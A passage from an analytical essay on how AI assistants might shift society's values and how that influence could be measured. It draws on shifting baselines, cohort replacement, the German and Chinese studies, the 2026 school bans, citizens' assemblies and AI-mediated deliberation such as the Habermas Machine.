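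A forecast of decline can be more misleading still. Under a biodiversity offset, a developer who destroys habitat in one place pays for a gain somewhere else. The gain may consist of protecting habitat that would otherwise have disappeared, which Simmonds (2019) calls an "averted loss" offset. In an invented example, a region has 1,100 hectares of woodland, down from 3,000 a century ago. A developer clears 100 hectares and pays to protect the other 1,000. Assume that the cleared woodland would have survived without the development. The result of the trade then depends on how much of the protected woodland would have disappeared without protection:

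| Baseline | Woodland in the baseline | Result of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| A century ago | 3,000 ha | −2,000 ha |
| Present | 1,100 ha | −100 ha |
| Forecast loss of 2% | 1,080 ha | −80 ha |
| Forecast loss of 10% | 1,000 ha | 0 ha |
| Forecast loss of 15% | 950 ha | +50 ha |

The region ends up with 1,000 hectares in every row, but if the forecast is bleak enough, clearing 100 hectares of woodland counts as a gain. Even if the 10% forecast is correct, "no net loss" here means the region has as little woodland as years of decline would have left. *Locking in loss*, by Maron, Bull and colleagues, objects to offset policies in Australia on these grounds. *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* (Bull, Maron and colleagues, 2015) adds that offset policies can give people an incentive to entrench or worsen the decline, since a steeper decline makes each protected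 hectare worth more.

South Australia requires offsets to deliver benefits 10% greater than the damage, according to Pannell Discussions, a blog on environmental economics. The developer in the example would then need a gain of 110 hectares, and a forecast loss of 11% would be enough to show it, so the extra margin helps only if the forecast is made honestly.

Forecasts of public values have the same weakness. Suppose that trust in strangers falls from 50% to 45% after an AI assistant becomes popular. If its developer forecasts that trust would have fallen to 40% without the assistant, the assistant seems to have raised trust by 5 points. If the forecast is 48%, the assistant seems to have lowered it by 3. The developer benefits from a lower forecast, so someone else should do the forecasting, preferably before the assistant is released.

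### Where the comparison with values breaks down

The syndrome carries over to values in several respects. Values often change gradually, and people who grow up after a change may not know it happened. Young people may hear little from their elders about what most people used to think, or may not believe what they hear. Old surveys can help by showing what people used to think, much as old bird counts help in ecology.

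A young fisher who learns how many grouper the old fishers used to catch corrects a factual mistake, and nearly everyone would agree that the stock is in a worse state than it was. A young American who learns how few adults supported same-sex marriage in 1996 also learns a fact about the past, but it gives her no reason to think her own view is mistaken. Surveys can count how many people hold a value, but anyone who ranks one set of values above another must rely on values that the change under examination may have shaped.

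Ecologists also have to make some of these judgments. In parts of Arizona, pine forests have become much denser over the past century because people suppressed fires. Rural residents were less willing to accept thinning, perhaps because they were used to dense forest and struggled to see a thinned one as healthy. Counting the trees would not settle the disagreement, because here more trees are a sign of damage. Still, ecologists can appeal to facts about fire and the forest's history, and the residents might accept them. It is harder to find a neutral fact that would settle whether a society should value obedience more than independence.

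The older norm may also have been the worse one. In the Indian villages that Jensen and Oster studied, women were more accepting of wife-beating before cable television arrived. Granddaughters who don't know this are missing some history, but nobody should want to restore the older norm. Conservationists speak of "lifting baselines" when conditions improve and people forget how bad things used to be. This forgetting is also a problem, because people who assume that a protection has always existed may not see how easily they could lose it.

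The syndrome therefore matters mainly when baselines are used to measure change. It is a reason to distrust people who say that little has changed, but it doesn't give an earlier generation's values more authority.

### How could anyone test for it?

No study appears to have tested for shifting baseline syndrome in values that AI has changed. Soga and Gaston's later review covers only perceptions of the environment. For chatbots, generational amnesia would still be hard to find because every adult was alive before ChatGPT, but personal amnesia is already possible.

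Researchers could look for personal amnesia in a panel whose members answered questions about their values in 2020. They would ask these people what they think now and what they remember answering in 2020. If most of those who had changed sides believed they had always held their present view, that would suggest personal amnesia. However, people also waver between answers, as those in the kidney experiment did, and some who had switched sides for this reason would be right to say their view had not changed. The test would work best on questions where far more people had switched than wavering could explain.

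To prepare for a test of generational amnesia, researchers could ask people of different ages what share of the public held a particular view in 2018 and compare their guesses with surveys from that year. They could repeat this every few years with new samples. They should also ask how people made their guesses, because someone who checks with a chatbot is relying on the kind of system whose influence the researchers want to judge.

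## What standing do the values of people raised with AI assistants have?

Researchers can ask adults what they thought before ChatGPT, but a child who has always had an AI assistant has no earlier views to report. Her values therefore can't serve as a baseline for measuring AI's influence.

The usual reasons for discounting the values of people raised with AI assistants are weak reasons to give those people less of a say as adults, whether a society is making laws or a developer is picking an alignment target. They are good reasons, though, to protect children from some kinds of influence.

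### How much AI do young people use?

Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. In the survey, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly. The 9-year-olds were about 5 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of them will remember much from before it.

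Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed a slightly older group, 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, between May and August 2026 (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The respondents were roughly 11 to 18 when ChatGPT came out, so most of them already had some views of their own.

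Estimates of how often young people use AI vary. In the Gallup study, about 20% of those in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. But the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports daily use by 36% of American teenagers and 46% of Brazilian ones. The two surveys covered different ages, and Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of its 16 countries.

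People "raised with AI" have therefore had very different childhoods. Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Others use one a few times a month for homework, and 27% of the American 13-year-olds had never tried one. A rule that discounted people's values by year of birth would ignore these differences.

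### Impressionable years and cohort replacement

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people form their basic social and political attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, roughly between 18 and 25, and change them less afterwards. Krosnick and Alwin (1989) found support for it in American election surveys. If the hypothesis is right, much of the change in a society's values should come from cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different attitudes reach adulthood.

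Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how settled adults' views are, using 183 questions that the US General Social Survey had asked the same people three times. If people make lasting changes to their views, someone who answers "no" and then "yes" is more likely to say "yes" the third time than someone who answers "yes" and then "no". If people waver around a settled view, the order of their first two answers makes no difference. Most questions fitted the second pattern better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

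Researchers disagree about how stable people's attitudes are over their lives. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while longer ones find that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have reached different conclusions partly because they asked whether people change but not how much.

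Kiley and Vaisey's test shows whether individuals' changes last, but not how much of a society's change comes from replacement, a share that differs between issues. Baunach (2011) estimated that replacement accounted for about a third of the change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006, and people changing their minds for two-thirds. Kiley and Vaisey would expect more individual change than usual on such a prominent issue, so replacement may well account for more of the change on less prominent ones.

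Replacement is slow but steady. Assume that 2% of an electorate is new each year, which is slightly high for a country where most people live past 80. If the oldest voters leave first, the newcomers' share after t years is

2t%,

so they make up 20% after 10 years and half after 25. (The formula 1 − 0.98ᵗ, which gives only 40% after 25 years, assumes that new voters are as likely to die as old ones.) Count everyone who was under 10 at ChatGPT's release as raised with AI assistants. The oldest of them will turn 18 at the end of 2030, and they will be half of the electorate around the end of 2055. With a turnover of 1.6% a year, this happens in about 2062.

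The yearly effect on public opinion is

0.02 × (support among new voters − support among those who die).

In the invented example from the first section, 74% of people who grew up with assistants supported the policy. If support among the voters who die is 50%, replacing them with these young people adds 0.48 points a year to overall support. If 70% of the same young people would have supported the policy without AI, replacement would have added 0.40 points a year anyway, and AI accounts for only the other 0.08.

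Estimating that 70% would mean separating the effects of age, current events and generation. Since

age = year of survey − year of birth,

analysts cannot separate all three without an additional assumption, such as that the effect of age is the same as it was for earlier generations.

### Do the marks of an upbringing last?

Germany's division is the best-known test. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to say the state, even after the researchers adjusted for economic circumstances. The gap was especially large among older people, and older East Germans had lived under communism for longer. Accumulated experience could explain this pattern at least as well as an imprint from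 youth.

The gap was also narrowing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close in one to two generations, with about a third of the convergence coming from younger generations replacing older ones and two-thirds from individuals changing their views. Upbringing therefore had a lasting effect on people's views, but they could still change them.

West Germany is an imperfect baseline here. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) showed that East and West already differed before the division, for example in the size of the working class, and that many people fled the East before the Berlin Wall went up. Some of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with communism.

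China offers a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. Its provinces introduced a new senior high school politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had started high school just too early for the new textbooks. Government documents stated which attitudes the reform was meant to produce, so the researchers knew in advance which changes to look for. Students who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, though the evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. Students at an elite university may respond to textbooks in unusual ways, but the researchers could still detect the effects of changing one school subject years later.

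Neither study concerns AI, and assistants may have weaker or less uniform effects than a national textbook. But the studies make it hard to dismiss the worry that the effects of early influence can last after the influence ends.

### Reasons to give these values less weight

One argument comes from the theory of adaptive preferences, according to which people's wants can shrink, without their noticing, to fit what they can get. Satisfying those wants is then a poor sign that things are going well for them. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in rural India who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme showed them that it could be different.

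A teenager who has only ever confided in an agreeable chatbot might say she doesn't want friends who argue with her. She may be right about what she wants, but she has never tried the alternative.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because adaptation requires a missing option, and most young people do have the option of in-person friendship. Across the countries in the Gallup study, a median of 93% had a close friend they saw in person. The argument also needs an independent standard for what people lack, such as Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason and relationships with others. By that standard, a preference is suspect because the person lacks something important, whether or not AI was involved. Nussbaum's remedy is to give people the missing option and listen to them again, rather than give their answers less weight.

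Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) gives a second argument. Feinberg held that children have some rights "in trust". A small child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her future right to choose by closing off options now. One of his cases was the US Supreme Court's 1972 decision to let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, with an education that could prepare them for farm life and little else. An assistant might narrow a child's future in a similar way if her parents set it to give only their church's answers, or if its maker designed it to keep her talking when she might have gone out.

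Feinberg held that adults should leave the choice to the child's future self, but he saw a difficulty, because adults' decisions help determine who that self will be. He answered that a child has some character of her own from early on and can gradually take a larger part in shaping it. Adults can respect this without being neutral, which no parent could be.

This is probably the better of the two arguments about AI and childhood, but it does not support discounting the values of people raised with AI assistants. If someone narrowed a child's future, they wronged her, and giving her less of a say as an adult would punish her for what they did.

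### Why her vote should still count in full

East Germans grew up under a one-party state with its own youth organisations and a compulsory ideology, and they received full votes in the first all-German election in December 1990. The Federal Constitutional Court even required a separate 5% threshold for parties in the East, because they had had so little time to organise. If that upbringing did not justify discounting people's votes, it is hard to see how growing up with an AI assistant could.

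By the same reasoning, we would have to discount the values of far too many other people. Cable television seems to have changed what some Indian women thought about domestic violence, and Brazilian soap operas changed how many children women had. Religious parents usually try to shape their children's deepest values, and often succeed. Nobody's values are free of outside influence, so we can't make that the standard for giving them full weight.

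Someone who favors discounting these values might reply that AI is different because a few companies reach very many children, in private, with systems that adapt to each child. These differences are real, and they may affect whether a particular value is a person's own, which is the concern of historical theories of autonomy. But to judge that, we would need to examine how the person came to hold the value, and we can learn very little about that from their date of birth.

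Democracies also have a reason to refuse such weights even where the influence was bad. Equal citizenship means that nobody has to prove the quality of their upbringing before they vote. Someone would have to set the weight, and that person could decide elections. Suppose that people raised with AI make up 30% of voters and 74% of them support a policy, compared with 44% of everyone else. With equal votes, support is

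0.3 × 74 + 0.7 × 44 = 53%.

If each of the younger people counts as half a vote, it is

(0.15 × 74 + 0.7 × 44) / 0.85 ≈ 49%,

and the policy fails. The extra power goes to older voters, whom AI has also influenced. The discount doesn't even work as a lasting protection, because once everyone has grown up with AI, everyone has the same half vote and the weights cancel out.

Unlike someone running an election, a developer that surveys the public to choose an alignment target may reasonably want to know whether an opinion rests on a mistake that its own product spread. If so, the developer can correct the mistake and ask again. But giving less weight to a whole generation's answers would raise much the same objection as it would in an election, especially if the resulting systems affect that generation for longer than anyone else.

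### Restricting the influence in advance

A middle position is to restrict how others may shape children's values, but to give people's values full standing once they are adults. Societies already do this in other areas. Sweden, for example, bans television advertising aimed at children under 12, but it does not discount the preferences of adults who saw advertising as children.

The main attraction is timing, because legislators can act before any adult's standing is in question. The position has three difficulties, though.

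Restrictions on AI assistants also shape children's values. A government that controls what assistants may tell children can influence them in much the same way as China's government did through its politics textbooks. The risk of this is smaller if the rules restrict methods of influence rather than conclusions. A rule might forbid an assistant to campaign on contested political questions, or to discourage a child from seeing friends, without prescribing what she should think about politics or her friends. Feinberg's test is useful here because it depends on whether a practice leaves the child with fewer possibilities, so people can apply it without agreeing on which she should choose.

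AI may also influence the adults who write the rules, and they may mistake their own discomfort for harm to children. Children's views provide a partial check on the adults' judgment, and they do not always favour more technology. Gould (2026), in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, quotes a 17-year-old who wants AI kept out of education altogether. The rules should also be easy for these children to repeal when they grow up, so that the older generation does not lock in its own preferences.

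Finally, restrictions may fail. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but more than a third of American 9-year-olds have used one. Restrictions also can't help people who have already grown up with assistants. That is tolerable only because they can still change their minds, as many East Germans did, and it is a reason to keep alternatives to AI available to adults too.

### What could the 2026 school bans reveal?

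In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from a programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles blocked AI tools for an estimated 378,000 students of all ages (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Neither ban keeps children away from AI entirely, so neither provides the unexposed group that researchers lack elsewhere.

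The Los Angeles block applies only to the district's laptops and tablets, so students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices. New York still allows teachers to use AI for planning, and Gould found that students see AI output in slideshows, quizzes and a large poster of a school mascot. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, adds that Google now puts AI summaries above its search results by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries, but students can hardly avoid reading them.

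School tools may also account for only a small part of children's AI use. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two randomised trials in which 40% to 47% of students never used the AI platform on offer, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. In the Common Sense survey, children who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it. If a child uses AI at home for an hour once a week and a school platform for five minutes a week, removing the platform would cut her weekly use from 65 minutes to 60, or by about 8%.

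If AI's total effect on some value were 5 points and grew in proportion to use, the ban would change that value by about 0.4 points. Two random samples would need roughly 120,000 students each to reduce the margin of error to 0.4 points. The true reduction could be larger, because the Los Angeles block also covers ordinary chatbots on school laptops. It would probably be largest for poorer children, since Common Sense Media found that access to computers depends on household income much more than access to phones does.

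Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. New York's moratorium covers eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, so researchers could compare children born a few days apart on either side of the school-entry cut-off. But high schools may use AI only in a few kinds of class and in pilot programmes, which had not started by early October, so the two groups had almost the same official access. In Los Angeles, the earlier policy had allowed approved tools only for students aged 13 and over, so the ban took little away from younger children. They could serve as a comparison for older students if researchers also had figures for both ages from a similar district without a ban. Researchers would also need surveys from before September 2026, and the ban would have to last. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but softened their positions within the year, as Mills Rodrigo (2026)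 recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

The bans are better suited to questions about school itself, such as whether students ask classmates for help more often, or what they regard as cheating. New York's pilots could be even more informative. The city plans to offer five AI programmes to at most 50,000 high-school students, in no more than five classes per school. If it chose those classes by lottery and surveyed students' values before and after, it would have a proper experiment. In some of the pilots, though, the experiment would measure the effect of about 15 or 20 minutes of supervised AI a week on teenagers, most of whom already use AI at home.

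## Can citizens deliberating without AI show which values are their own?

A society could bring people of all ages together to discuss a question without AI, instead of giving some people's values less weight. The assembly can show which views hold up after people hear good arguments against them, which gives its conclusions some authority. But it is a poor measure of AI's influence, because AI may already have shaped the views members arrive with, and because the discussion itself changes minds.

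### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative poll starts as an ordinary survey of a random sample of the public. Organisers then invite the same people to spend a few days discussing the topics. Before they arrive, an advisory committee whose members disagree checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance. Participants talk in small groups, with moderators trained not to hint at their own opinions, and agree on questions for panels of competing experts. At the end they answer the survey again in private. They never vote as a group, so they have less reason to go along with the majority. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without reading the briefings or joining the discussions.

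America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, in groups of about 13, they discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three finished. The control group had 844 people. Some of the shifts were very large:

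| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The two parties started far apart on 26 of the proposals and moved closer together on 22 of them, while the control group hardly changed. People who had answered 0 or 10 on the 11-point scale could only move toward the middle, but on all 26 proposals they did so significantly more than similar people in the control group.

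These shifts in opinion need not be shifts in values. Democrats who turned against the newborn bonds were worried about the cost and the national debt, but they may have cared about poor children as much as before.

Some of the effects faded, but about a year later participants and the control group still differed significantly in how they intended to vote, according to Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

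### Ireland's assembly on abortion

A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and votes on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 randomly selected members and a chair appointed by the government. Its first topic was the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 addition to the constitution that in effect banned abortion. Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups and six women affected by the ban, as the chair told a committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2017).

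In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full, 57% voted to let parliament legislate on abortion instead, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, in most cases up to a set week of pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66% came from votes on different questions, so their closeness doesn't show that the assembly shared the country's views. The assembly's nearest equivalent to the referendum was its ballot on keeping the amendment, where 87% wanted change. On that comparison, the assembly was about 20 points more liberal than the electorate, although some of the 87% may have wanted only a small change.

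The assembly's membership may explain part of this gap. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020) surveyed the members for *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, but the organisers did not let the researchers ask about abortion until the third weekend. By then, only 9% of members wanted to keep the ban, compared with 23% in a national poll. Recruiters had told people what the assembly would discuss, and conservatives seem to have declined more often. The undecided members, about 30% of those who answered, then moved mostly in a liberal direction.

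### Which values would survive?

A deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public would think if it had time, balanced information and a chance to talk with people who disagree. A view that survives this process has faced serious objections in a discussion among equals. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between people whose values drift because of pressure or manipulation and people who change their values after reconsidering what is important and would endorse the change after further deliberation.

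In this sense, a value can be someone's own even if it came from a chatbot, just as it can if it came from a parent. Suppose an assistant persuades a woman that her city should take in more refugees. If she still thinks so after a weekend assembly with people who disagree, she has good reason to consider the view hers. The assembly would also have served its purpose if she dropped the view after learning there that the assistant's figures were wrong.

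Deliberation only tests views that somebody in the room challenges. If nearly everyone had picked up the same assumption from the same few AI assistants, it could go unmentioned all weekend. Organisers could partly prevent this by using old surveys to find views that have become much more common since 2022 and inviting speakers who reject them.

### Where AI gets in

America in One Room and the Irish assembly on abortion both took place before ChatGPT was released. Organisers today would have to keep AI out deliberately, after deciding what that means. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, list 12 tasks that either people or AI could do in a deliberation, including balancing the membership, choosing topics, summarising contributions, structuring arguments, checking facts, spotting disruption and translating. In AI-free deliberation, no AI system informs,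 moderates or summarises, which rules out using AI for most of these tasks. Translation is a harder case, because banning machine translation could exclude members who don't speak the main language well, unless the organisers can pay for interpreters.

Even with a strict rule for the meeting room, AI has several other ways in:

- **Briefings.** Staff may draft them with a chatbot, or rely on reports that other people wrote with one.
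- **Experts.** A speaker who prepared with an assistant may repeat its selection of evidence without knowing it.
- **Public submissions.** The Irish assembly received more than 13,000. Today many would probably be AI-written, and staff would be tempted to have AI summarise them.
- **Phones at night.** A member who is unsure about something an expert said can ask a chatbot at the hotel.
- **Members' existing views.** These include whatever AI has contributed to them over several years.

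Organisers can control the first four to some extent. They could ask authors and speakers to declare any use of AI, and then publish the declarations. They could also collect members' phones for a weekend. Longer assemblies like Ireland's give members more time to think, but they are much harder to protect because members go home for weeks between meetings and can consult an AI assistant there.

Organisers cannot remove the views that members bring with them, but they could at least record how much each member uses AI and set quotas so that the assembly includes heavy users, light users and people who avoid it.

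### Deliberation is an influence too

In the invented example near the start, 60% of the country supports a policy. Support among members of an AI-free assembly also starts at 60%, but falls to 51% by the end. Attributing the 9-point drop to AI's earlier influence assumes that deliberation removed everything AI had contributed to members' views and changed nothing else.

Let a be AI's effect on present support, r the share of that effect that deliberation removes, and d the change that deliberation would have caused in a public without AI. Then

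60 − 51 = ra − d, so a = (9 + d)/r.

The same assembly result is compatible with very different effects of AI:

| Share of AI's effect removed (r) | Change deliberation would cause anyway (d) | AI's effect (a) |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 9 points |
| Half | None | 18 points |
| All | −6 points | 3 points |
| All | +6 points | 15 points |

America in One Room suggests that deliberation alone can shift opinion by a large amount. Democrats' support for the newborn bonds fell by 41 points over one weekend in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If the same shift happened today, subtracting opinion after deliberation from present opinion would attribute all 41 points to AI.

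This objection does little to weaken the authorising use. Defenders of assemblies claim that people reached the result under good conditions, and this doesn't require the result to match what people thought before AI or would think without it. The quality of those conditions therefore matters more than the match.

### Organisers, small numbers and everyone else

Organisers influence the result even if they try hard to be fair. In Ireland, the government chose the topic, and the chair chose the speakers with the help of expert advisers. More groups asked to speak than there was time for, so the chair also chose among them. The ballots were held in sequence, and the result of one determined what members voted on next. None of this suggests bias, and the assembly published its papers and transcripts. But another chair acting in equally good faith could have arranged a different programme and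 got a different vote.

Chance also affects the results. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that the 57% for letting parliament legislate was 51 votes to 38. If seven members had switched sides, the proposal would have lost. Even a perfectly random sample of 89 voters would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Her.ie reported that the 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons was 52 votes to 29. Those 52 then split over time limits, with 25 in favour of 12 weeks, 23 of 22 weeks and 4 of no limit.

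A larger assembly would reduce the role of chance, but it would still be unclear why its members should speak for everyone else. They represent the public at first because they resemble it, but by the end they have learned things that most people have not, and they no longer resemble it in the respect that matters. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised this objection, and Farrell and colleagues discuss her suggestion that such assemblies may be superfluous. Ireland addressed this problem by treating the assembly's votes as recommendations, which parliament considered before the whole electorate decided.

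That is a good answer for a constitution, but it limits what an AI-free assembly can achieve. Voters in a referendum today could consult AI assistants, so the final decision would not be free of AI's influence. An AI developer could similarly treat an assembly's conclusions as advice about its alignment target, publish them and let the wider public respond, but it should not choose the speakers.

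### The case for letting AI help

Keeping AI out also has drawbacks, because human facilitators are expensive, have opinions of their own, and cannot combine the written views of a thousand people. The best-known attempt to improve on them is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

In groups of up to five, each participant writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group one or more of the winners. Participants criticise the statement they like best, the system revises it, and they vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

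Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, so the advantage was real but not overwhelming.

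The groups were also less divided afterwards, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction. The same arguments may have persuaded people in each group, or the shared mediator may have steered them. The researchers checked whether bias in the statements predicted how participants changed their minds and found no relationship. That is reassuring about this system, but a newer one would need to be tested separately.

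The participants never spoke to one another, so the experiment provides little evidence of how AI would affect a real assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe makes the more basic criticism that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, since people can deliberate well and still disagree. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

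Later work gives AI a larger role. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI could brief participants, help less articulate ones express their views, and combine the conclusions of 100 tables of ten people in stages. They warn that one-to-one coaching carries a risk of manipulation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that a growing number of experiments and field trials support this kind of help, as long as people exchange the arguments and reach the conclusions themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up participants' time even with an AI mediator. Since the citizens would not have discussed the issue themselves, the result could hardly show which of their values survive discussion.

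AI may also put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of deliberation tasks and randomly varied whether AI or a human would do them. With AI, willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise and organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use. They were about as willing to have AI check facts as to have a human do it.

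The effects are small, and the respondents were judging descriptions, whereas those who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements had used it. But the reluctance was concentrated among people who see large risks or few benefits in AI. An AI-assisted assembly might therefore attract too few sceptics, which would be a serious flaw if its topic were AI.

### A trial with parallel assemblies

The best way to find out whether AI changes the outcome would be to run many assemblies on the same question and randomly choose which ones use AI. Recruits would have to agree to join either kind before learning which they would be in. Otherwise AI sceptics might avoid the AI-assisted assemblies, and the comparison would mix AI's effect with a difference in membership. Both kinds would use the same timetable, speakers and human-written briefings. In the AI-assisted assemblies, an AI system would also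 answer members' questions, help them put their views into words and summarise the discussion. A control group would answer the same surveys as the assembly members but would not deliberate.

One pair of assemblies would reveal very little. Suppose that each has 100 members and that support is near 50%, so random selection alone gives each result a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that assemblies run under identical rules differ by a further 4 points, because of their moderators or a few persuasive members. With k assemblies of each kind, the margin of error for the difference between them is

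1.96 × √(2(5² + 4²)/k).

The margin of error is about 18 points for a single pair, 6 points for ten of each kind and 4 points for twenty, which would require 4,000 members. Researchers should decide beforehand how close the results have to be to count as agreement. If the limit is 5 points and the margin of error is 4, the two averages would have to be within a point of each other. Failing to find a significant difference would not establish agreement, because a small trial would usually fail to find one. Adjusting for members' answers to the first survey would make the estimates more precise.

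If AI-free and AI-assisted assemblies reached different conclusions, researchers would want to know whether AI had steered people or had helped them understand the question better. Running assemblies with assistants from different companies would help them tell, because steering would be the more likely explanation if the conclusions varied with the assistant. If the AI-free and AI-assisted assemblies agreed, developers could use the cheaper kind with more confidence. But agreement would not show that either result was free of AI's influence, since members of both would arrive with views they had formed while living with AI.

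A further experiment could estimate r, the share of that earlier influence that deliberation removes. Some weeks before a set of AI-free assemblies met, researchers could have the future members of half the assemblies talk with a persuasive chatbot. Participants would consent beforehand to an exercise of this kind and receive a full explanation afterwards. Suppose support differed by 10 points between the two halves before deliberation and by 4 points after it. Some of that 6-point drop would be ordinary fading, so the researchers would also need people who talked with the chatbot but did not deliberate. If the chatbot's effect on them had faded from 10 points to 8 over the same period, deliberation would have removed 4 of the remaining 8 points, and r would be one half.

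In both experiments, the researchers should survey members again after six months and a year, since a difference might fade or only appear later. They could also repeat the AI-free assemblies every few years with new members and the same materials. If the new assemblies reached different conclusions, that would show that the AI-free standard had changed, but it would not prove that AI was responsible.

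*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested part of this design on a small scale. Before discussing a policy in groups, some participants reflected on it with an AI guide, some did a static version of the exercise, and a control group did neither. From start to finish, opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. During the discussion, the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group shrank by an average of 0.37 points in the control groups, 0.45 in the static groups and 0.56 in the AI groups. AI might therefore reduce disagreement without affecting where the average opinion ends up, so a trial with full assemblies should measure the spread of opinion as well as the average. It should also examine why the spread narrows, because the figures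 would be the same whether people had come to understand one another better or had merely stopped objecting.

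## Should the standard be what people would value after ideal reflection?

Members of an assembly have only a few weekends and limited information, and persuasive members sometimes sway the others. Some philosophers instead ask what people would value with full information, clear thinking and enough time. Their answers give good reasons to treat present values as open to correction. They are a much weaker source of specific values for AI systems to serve, because reasonable ways of idealising people lead to different results. The standard is also no longer independent of AI if AI systems do some of the reflecting.

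### Ideal observers, informed desires and extrapolated volition

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an "ideal observer" would approve of it. This imaginary person knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly. They are impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a person's existing desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid confrontation with the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) saw a problem with asking what a fully informed person would want. Someone who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but an ordinary person might. He therefore asked what a fully informed version of someone would want the actual, less informed person to want.

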